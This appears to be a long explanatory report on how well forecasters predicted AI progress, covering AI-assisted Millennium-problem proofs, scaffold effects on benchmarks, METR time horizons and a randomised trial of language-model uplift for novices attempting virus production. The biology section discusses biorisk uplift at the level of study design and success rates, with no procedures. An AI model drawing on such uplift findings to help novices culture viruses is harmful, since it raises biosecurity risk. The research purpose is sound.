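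In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador tried to measure how widely the proof drew on different fields. Zador divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers. A program then assigned each step of five Lean proofs to a field and counted how often a step in one field used a step in another. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed fields. Both figures were higher than those for the other four proofs, which were the Navier-Stokes proof and three proofs found by people.

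The method is rough because the program assigned whole files of the Riemann proof to fields, based on the names of the files and the results in them. It used an even cruder method for the Navier-Stokes proof and one of the human proofs. Some of the Riemann proof's breadth may also come from background theory that had to be built in Lean. Even if the program's classifications are taken at face value, 71% of the Riemann proof's links stayed within a single field.

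The Navier-Stokes proof combined much more closely related work. Its central method came from other researchers working on the same equations and had been in print for several years. Researchers neglected it more because it was out of fashion than because it came from a distant field, since most of them were using computer simulations and leaving out the external force.

Claude's August paper is perhaps the best documented case of a tool borrowed from another field. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the numbers where the function equals zero, which are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude (2026) lists among its key words Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem of linear algebra. The theorem covers expressions such as *x*² + 4*xy* + *y*², which can be rewritten as a sum of plus and minus squares in many ways, but always with the same number of each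 sign. Number theorists already had a formula linking the zeros to the primes. The paper uses sign counts of this kind to study the zeros' side of the formula, and estimates the size of the primes' side. Its subject codes cover both number theory and matrix theory. All mathematicians learn some linear algebra, though, so the borrowing was not very distant.

### Better models, more agents or proof checking

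Nobody has published an ablation like AlphaGo's for either proof, so it is uncertain how much each part contributed. The available evidence suggests the models contributed more than the other parts.

The new OpenAI model needed only about 100 agents and 50 hours (5,000 agent-hours) for the Euler equations with no outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year on a different version of the same problem, using earlier models for much of that time. Their sudden success in August suggests that better models made the difference, although by then they also understood the problem better. In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of which came from a single prompt. That would be hard to explain if success depended mainly on organising thousands of agents.

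The number of agents probably mattered more for Navier-Stokes. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, which is 176 times the Euler effort. Codex could pool ideas only because several groups had explored different ones. But it is unclear how much of this effort OpenAI needed. It started agents on every open Millennium problem and reported a solution to only one, although it moved many agents off the others before they had spent much time on them. The Riemann proof came instead from an expert who worked with Claude for months. Alpöge's timeline for the final stage runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result on Stepanov's method, to 16 November.

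Lean was used more to confirm the Navier-Stokes proof than to find it. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours, after the other agents had finished. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes this kind of work as "excruciatingly tedious" for people until very recently.

For the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to see how mathematicians could have accepted the proof without Lean. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and released 17 million lines of Lean code instead. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

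1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Mathlib statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The number theorist Rubinstein separately checked the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the earlier length, and it also passed.

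A 940-page draft proof by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day as Alpöge's but was written without Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

The proof has been checked, but it is still hard to understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but relies on the Lean code for their proofs.

Proof checking probably also helps AI systems find proofs, because they can discard failed attempts without asking a person, as AlphaProof did. Neither OpenAI's account nor Alpöge's letter, as Mowshowitz quotes it, mentions Lean being used this way here.

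### Whether FrontierMath had given enough warning

A sceptic could reply that forecasters did not need to consider combinations of fields, because the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Anyone following the score would have known that models were becoming very good at mathematics.

This explains most of the earlier misses. Todd expected slower progress on FrontierMath, so his 7% came partly from misjudging models' general mathematical ability. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. He had some reason to discount that gap, because language models had won Olympiad gold in July 2025 after training largely on problems with short, checkable answers. The researchers surveyed in 2024 had even less evidence, because they answered before most of this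 progress.

It explains the 5% from summer 2026 less well, because those forecasters could already see much of the rise. A high score on FrontierMath shows that a model can solve problems that people have already solved, but not how much further it could go, especially when the score is near 100%. The score also doesn't distinguish between the six open problems, whereas specialists on the fluid equations knew that one method was close to working. A forecaster would have needed to consider that method together with how fast models were improving and a company's willingness to spend millions of dollars.

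That makes the summer forecast a possible combination miss, but nobody outside OpenAI could have tested one important part, the company's new model, which did not begin training until 28 August. There is also no record of what the forecasters thought of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, so it is impossible to check whether they had judged the parts correctly.

The Riemann forecasts from that autumn fit the definition better. Tao had said that one way the problem might be solved was through a new connection between areas of mathematics, and by October OpenAI had shown what its models could do with an existing line of research. He still thought a solution needed something beyond current AI. His mistake was partly about the models, since he, like others, doubted that they could make the connection. Forecasts for the remaining Millennium problems changed sharply after the proof. Within about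 a week, the price on a prediction market for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction.

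## Software agents, tools and scaffolds

OpenAI produced its Navier-Stokes proof using thousands of agents with tools for working together. Most agents do ordinary work such as fixing bugs, but they depend just as much on the software around the model, called the scaffold. One model solved a third of a set of programming problems with a simple scaffold and nearly two thirds with a better one. Anyone who forecasts what AI systems will be able to do is therefore also forecasting scaffolds, even without meaning to. Forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks but much too low on hacking and revenue. Forecasts of how long a task agents can complete have been both too high and too low.

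### What a scaffold adds to a model

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold turns it into an agent by running each command the model writes and sending back the output, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop ends when the model submits its work or uses up its budget.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) describe a deliberately simple scaffold in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. It gives the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stops after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. If the session record grows too long for the model to read, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%, which is 146 more of the 500 problems. The leading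 scaffolds have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying, and often use more computing power on each problem.

Tools help because they give the model feedback. A model that writes a bug fix in one go can't test it. With a command line, it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

Retries help only on tasks that a model solves some of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last third, its average is 50%. Unlimited retries, with a perfect way to recognise success, would raise that only to 67%. Retries can help more on longer tasks. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus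 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably.

Different models also fail on different problems. Epoch AI found that 87% of SWE-bench Verified problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested. The best single score at the end of 2025 was 81%, so a scaffold that ran all those models and always picked the right answer would gain about six points.

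Several agents can also divide a job. Cotra describes a colleague's proposal to measure a long task by the calendar time a large human team would need, rather than the time one person would need. The two are about the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they can differ greatly for a project of several months, which is easier to divide. If teams of agents learn to divide work as people do, the horizons METR measures in one person's time could jump even though no single agent has become better at long tasks.

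### What memory was worth on ARC-AGI-3

Memory matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Some of the clearest measurements of the value of memory come from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It puts an agent into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the agent must explore and remember what it learns.

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that together tripled the score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning. The other, compaction, shortened the record of a long session to fit within what the model could read. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level,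 GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

The next models showed the same kind of gap:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's two figures for November, and Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that the 100% required an adapter for the company's own models.

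Constantin's title goes too far, because better models account for much of the rise in scores. The best models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test, and six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a standard scaffold that OpenAI had not designed. A better scaffold accounts for the last 37 points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffold already lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, so the better scaffold did not add memory to a model that had none.

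A forecaster asked in the summer what the best model would score in November could have correctly answered either 70% or 100%, depending on the scaffold. The standard scaffold is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same one. The adapted scaffold gives a better idea of what a customer or an attacker could do with the model.

### Scaffold gains in a common unit

An improvement from 33% to 62% on one test is hard to compare with one from 63% to 100% on another. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training computation that would have raised the model's score as much as the scaffold or other addition did. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and models trained with ten times as much computation also tend to score 15 points higher. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then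 tenfold.

The unit has become harder to use because, as Pimpale and colleagues note, developers no longer publish how much computation they used to train most leading models. Release dates are public, so newer estimates often use months of progress instead.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots built on language models forecast real events. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same kind of model without a scaffold. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so these scaffolds added the equivalent of roughly six to twelve months of model progress, with a middle value of nine. The winning bots typically made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for bots that won nothing, and most of the winners combined several forecasts.

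The nine-month figure probably overstates what an ordinary scaffold adds, because the five best bots out of several dozen will include some lucky ones. Scaffolds also made little visible difference in the earlier tournaments, when many bots still used weaker models and the choice of model mattered most.

Measuring a scaffold's value in months of model progress also makes the figure depend on how fast models improve. If models start to improve twice as fast, a scaffold worth nine months becomes worth four and a half, even though the scaffold hasn't changed.

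Whatever the unit, the gains are large enough that a forecast should specify which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, how much it may spend, and whether a score counts if the developer built the scaffold. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that inexpensive settings can decide the outcome. The exact budget may matter less. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that it seldom matters, because a model usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply. Cotra's forecasts about computer games specified a generic scaffold.

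### A forecast that stated its elicitation

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a two-step method to forecast the scores agents would reach on three benchmarks in January 2026, with separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and the best public ones.

1. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time: Elo = *a* + *b* × date. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
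2. They fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score: score = 1/(1 + e^−(*c* + *d* × Elo)).

Suppose that the best rating is 1,300 today and rises by 100 a year, and that the curve gives 50% at 1,300 and 73% at 1,400. It then gives 88% at 1,500. Although the rating rises steadily, the score gains 23 percentage points in the first year and 15 in the second, because it is getting closer to 100%.

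They compared this method with five others by hiding the later part of the record for 38 models and predicting it from the earlier part. The table shows the typical error, where 0.10 means about ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
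| Through a general score from other benchmarks | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting from the general score worked best, but it requires results on many benchmarks, which companies don't always publish. The team therefore used release dates and Elo ratings. The test was fairly easy because some prediction windows were only two months long and all six benchmarks asked models questions instead of giving agents tasks.

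For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Companies usually announce their best results, so the high-elicitation forecast is the right comparison, and it was six points too high. On Cybench they forecast 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high, and the result was 82%. On RE-Bench they forecast 0.73, with no separate figure for high elicitation, and the result was 1.13. They expected agents to match human experts on that benchmark around December 2026, about a year after it happened.

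Differences in elicitation explain the pattern better than reasoning models alone. Many groups had already worked hard on scaffolds for SWE-bench, but Pimpale and colleagues noted that far less effort had gone into Cybench and that METR had done little to elicit the RE-Bench scores. They had also warned that new reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering, might improve faster than their data implied. If that were the whole explanation, their forecast for SWE-bench Verified should have been too low as well.

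The gap between the two Cybench forecasts was therefore misleading. It implied that better scaffolds would bring a 90% score forward by only six months, from June 2027 to December 2026, compared with nearly two years on SWE-bench Verified. But a simple scaffold can come close to the best public one because nobody has put much effort into building a better one.

This is quite close to a combination miss, because the forecasters had measured the models properly but underestimated what the models would do with better elicitation. However, nobody has separated how much newer models and better scaffolds each contributed to the 2025 Cybench score. SWE-bench Verified was also closer to its ceiling, which leaves less room for a forecast to be too low.

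### The 2025 survey

The 421 people in the 2025 contest forecast the same three benchmarks and two others. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. They were fairly junior and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result four times in five, and we can use these intervals to check how well they judged their own uncertainty.

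| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

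Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66% to 73% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% in that row may be out of date.

Some of the accuracy was luck, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Before the announcement the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The final figure of 40% averages the two groups. Epoch AI's analyst had written in May that the score would clearly pass 50%.

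OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, shows how a scaffold can avoid a model's weakness. An agent can do many of the tasks by typing commands, without looking at the screen, although cautious forecasters had argued that the test required a model to understand what is on a screen, which language models did poorly. The test's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July, so the 73% is not strictly comparable with the 24.5% at the start of the year.

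Besides the three risk ratings that OpenAI later raised, the survey asked about a fourth, for persuasion. The median forecast gave a 40% chance of a higher rating, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so that forecast can't be checked. The weakest risk forecast was the 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Many participants doubted that a model could give much help to people without expertise in those areas.

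### Why revenue was harder than benchmarks

Part of the revenue error came from the survey. It gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure they were given, and actual revenue grew 4.8 times. If forecasters multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, the total error divides like this:

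30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

About half of the error came from the starting figure and half from the growth rate. Confusion between annualised revenue and revenue for the whole year probably mattered less, since only two of the 33 people who explained their forecasts were clearly using the full-year figure.

The remaining error may come from small errors compounding, since revenue is the number of customers times usage per customer times price. If each of these is 12% higher than expected, revenue is about 40% higher, because 1.12³ is about 1.4. A forecaster could be nearly right about all three and still miss the total by a lot. This would be a combination miss, but the survey didn't ask about the three factors separately, so nobody knows whether the forecasters had judged them well.

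A benchmark score also can't rise above 100%, so a forecaster who starts at 72% can't be very far off in either direction, while revenue has no such limit. Forecasters can extrapolate from clean past benchmark scores, but the survey's organisers had trouble finding even one reliable starting figure for revenue.

Coding agents contributed to the growth but don't explain much of the miss. Anthropic said in September 2025 that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. That revenue was under 2% of the three companies' combined total in December, though Claude Code's sales will have grown by then.

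Even the best forecasters missed the revenue figure. Cotra, who came third in the contest, overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicted revenue of $17 billion. *AI 2027* came closer, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI alone against an actual figure of about $20 billion, but it was published in April 2025, when four more months of data were available. Forecasters also erred in the other direction, expecting public concern about technology to rise much more than it did.

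### Forecasting the time horizon

A time horizon also depends on elicitation, meaning how much of a model's ability the testers manage to draw out. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. It fits a curve to the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Forecasting the horizon therefore means predicting what METR will get out of a model with a week or two of work.

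In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training much larger models, and the two together might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by then. Both happened, but without such a large combined effect, and GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but by much less than the optimistic case required.

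In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Six more weeks at that rate would bring the figure to about 35 hours, which is closer to the January forecast than to the March one.

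That conclusion depends on the new tasks being comparable with the old ones, and they may not be. METR's older tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, so nobody could test the March forecast on the tasks Cotra had in mind.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the doubling time while models were crossing the easy stretch would have expected too much progress afterwards. The doubling time has since become shorter, so an uneven scale can't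 explain why recent progress looked fast.

### How *AI 2027* has done

Of all these forecasts, *AI 2027* did the most to describe how advances reinforce one another, but it predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, estimated that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data arrived.

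Progress fell furthest short of the scenario on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Horizons are harder to grade because the published curve contained an error. They grew at 0.66 times the speed of that curve, but at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the model behind it. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including one that personal assistant agents would struggle to attract users while coding agents began to change the coding profession.

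The AI Futures Project repeatedly moved its dates earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, a system that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) stopped relying only on time horizons to set that date. They pointed out that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They turned to revenue and how much AI was speeding up programmers.

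Then in November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had forecast for five months later. The scenario's forecast of benchmark progress in 2025 had been too fast, but by this measure its forecast of the feedback between AI and AI research, the interaction it was written to describe, was too slow. This conclusion rests on one estimate with a wide range, and Anthropic had METR remove some of the supporting evidence from the published version.

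By contrast, Naam found that benchmark extrapolations overstated agents' horizons in real work, and the gap is even larger when the extrapolation is for the best model available. At the start of September 2026, that extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes in real work.

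The 80% threshold may account for some of that gap. If 15% of real assignments are impossible as given, perhaps because the agent lacks a password or background information, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks avoid such problems because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

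Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

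## Novices in a biology laboratory: a combination that was overestimated

Benchmark scores have also led forecasters to expect too much, and the best-documented case comes from biology. By early 2025, the leading language models were answering written questions about laboratory problems better than most virologists. Many specialists therefore expected the models to greatly help people with almost no laboratory experience. That summer the nonprofit Active Site tested this in a randomised trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would finish three core tasks, compared with 12% of novices who had only the internet. In the trial, 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet finished them.

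### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

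Before random assignment, all participants had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. After that they worked alone. The staff set goals but did not explain methods, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

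The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus. These represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and Active Site chose a type that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for these tasks and two others:

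| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models, so one or two more successes could have reversed the order. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

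The trial could not rule out a moderate benefit because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks, a larger share of the group with models reached that step. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

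### What forecasters expected

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for completing all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
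| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The overall forecast for the internet group was not far off. If every participant had a 12% chance of finishing, there would be about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people. The forecast for the group with models was much further from the result, and bad luck is a poor explanation for the miss. If every participant had a 27% chance of finishing, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.4%.

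Unlike the others, the virologists mainly overestimated how many beginners would succeed at all, perhaps because they have done such work for so long that they underrate its difficulty. They gave the highest figures for both groups, but their medians imply that models would raise the completion rate by a factor of 1.3, compared with about 2 for the superforecasters. The virologists' factor is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task.

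Comparisons between the groups of forecasters are uncertain because the groups were small. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and the superforecasters with both kinds of expert, and found no statistically significant difference. When they repeatedly drew random samples from the forecasts, superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in more than 75% of the samples. The order is probably real, but all 77 people were predicting a single trial, so a group that happened to be pessimistic would have looked skilful.

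Part of the error may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments.

### Written tests pointed the other way

Forecasters had underestimated language models on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. In an earlier survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on it. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. In a post published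 by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors adds that o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

The respondents also expected skill on the written test to have considerable practical use. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model matched the best team on the test.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory. It used eight sets of questions and problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a technical background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 people who could program each worked only with or only without them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval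 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

The fourfold gain started from a very low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the novices with models still got most answers wrong.

Even so, the results differed from those of the laboratory trial, although the two studies used some of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models made a clear difference when the work ended with an answer on a screen, but any difference they made to physical results was too small for the laboratory trial to detect.

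### Where the combination broke down

Only 16% of the group with models completed molecular cloning, the hardest core task for them, so at most 16% could have completed all three core tasks, well short of the 27% that forecasters expected. Someone who treated the tasks as independent would have had to expect about 65% success on each to forecast 27%. Novices with models reached that level only in cell culture.

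The tasks were not independent, which helped the participants. They had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, so anyone who produced the virus had passed two of the three tasks. Multiplying the rates for cloning and virus production gives 2.9% for the group with models. The actual figure was 5.2%, which suggests that people who managed one of these tasks were more likely to manage the other, but it was still far below the forecast.

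A common explanation is that models can supply instructions but not tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work. Both groups of novices rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. Experienced scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but it helps them less in the laboratory.

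However, tacit knowledge doesn't explain the pattern across tasks very well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most with that task. Models did worst on cloning, which involves more analysis at a desk.

A later reanalysis helps explain why. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND studied the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The cloning task began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right materials. But many of them had also requested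 wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt, and 12 of these (41%) completed the task.

If all 60 had made a workable choice and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 of the 77 people in the group, or 32%, would have completed the cloning task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. But only 18% produced the virus, so that task would have become the limit and the total would still have been below 27%. Bad advice from the models therefore accounts for part of the shortfall, and the difficulty of the physical work accounts for much of the rest.

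Test scores didn't predict the bad advice because experts write the test questions in precise technical terms. Novices often ask vaguer questions, and they may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor questions much worse than 2026 models do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the person could be the weaker part of the combination even in work done on a computer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, but those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

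This case is only partly a failure to forecast a combination, because the parts were misjudged too. The result was far from what forecasters had predicted, and slow progress in AI can't be the reason, because models were years ahead of forecasts on the virology test. But Hong and colleagues had overestimated the difficulty of cell culture and underestimated that of the other two core tasks, and the models' advice on cloning was worse than their test scores suggested. The clearest failure was in forecasting how much of a model's written skill a beginner could turn into physical results.

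### Newer models and a repeat trial

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they think a new trial could find a larger benefit.

Newer models still have trouble putting a whole plan together. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan this kind of work on paper. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system tested, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full plan. The models could simulate many individual operations and seldom lacked basic knowledge, but they missed checks that an experienced biologist would routinely make. After ten attempts per task, 14 of the 50 tasks remained unsolved. If every task had a 27% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 48 of them, so the failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Even when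 one of the ten plans was right, a novice would have to recognise which one.

Interpreting results is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it partly because existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. This difference may be another reason why earlier scores overstated how useful models would be to a beginner.

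The trial might underestimate what people could do with the same models. METR points out in its post that such a trial measures a model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it, and that people may take months to learn to use a model well or to build tools around it. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which made the tasks easier than a real project.

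Laboratory trials also have difficulty keeping up with new models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year for a team of four, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR's post proposes running a trial about every six months to check how well faster written tests predict practical results. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

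Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters predicted what a repeat would find, this time knowing the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. In a group of 77 novices, 7% is about five people, only one more than in 2025.

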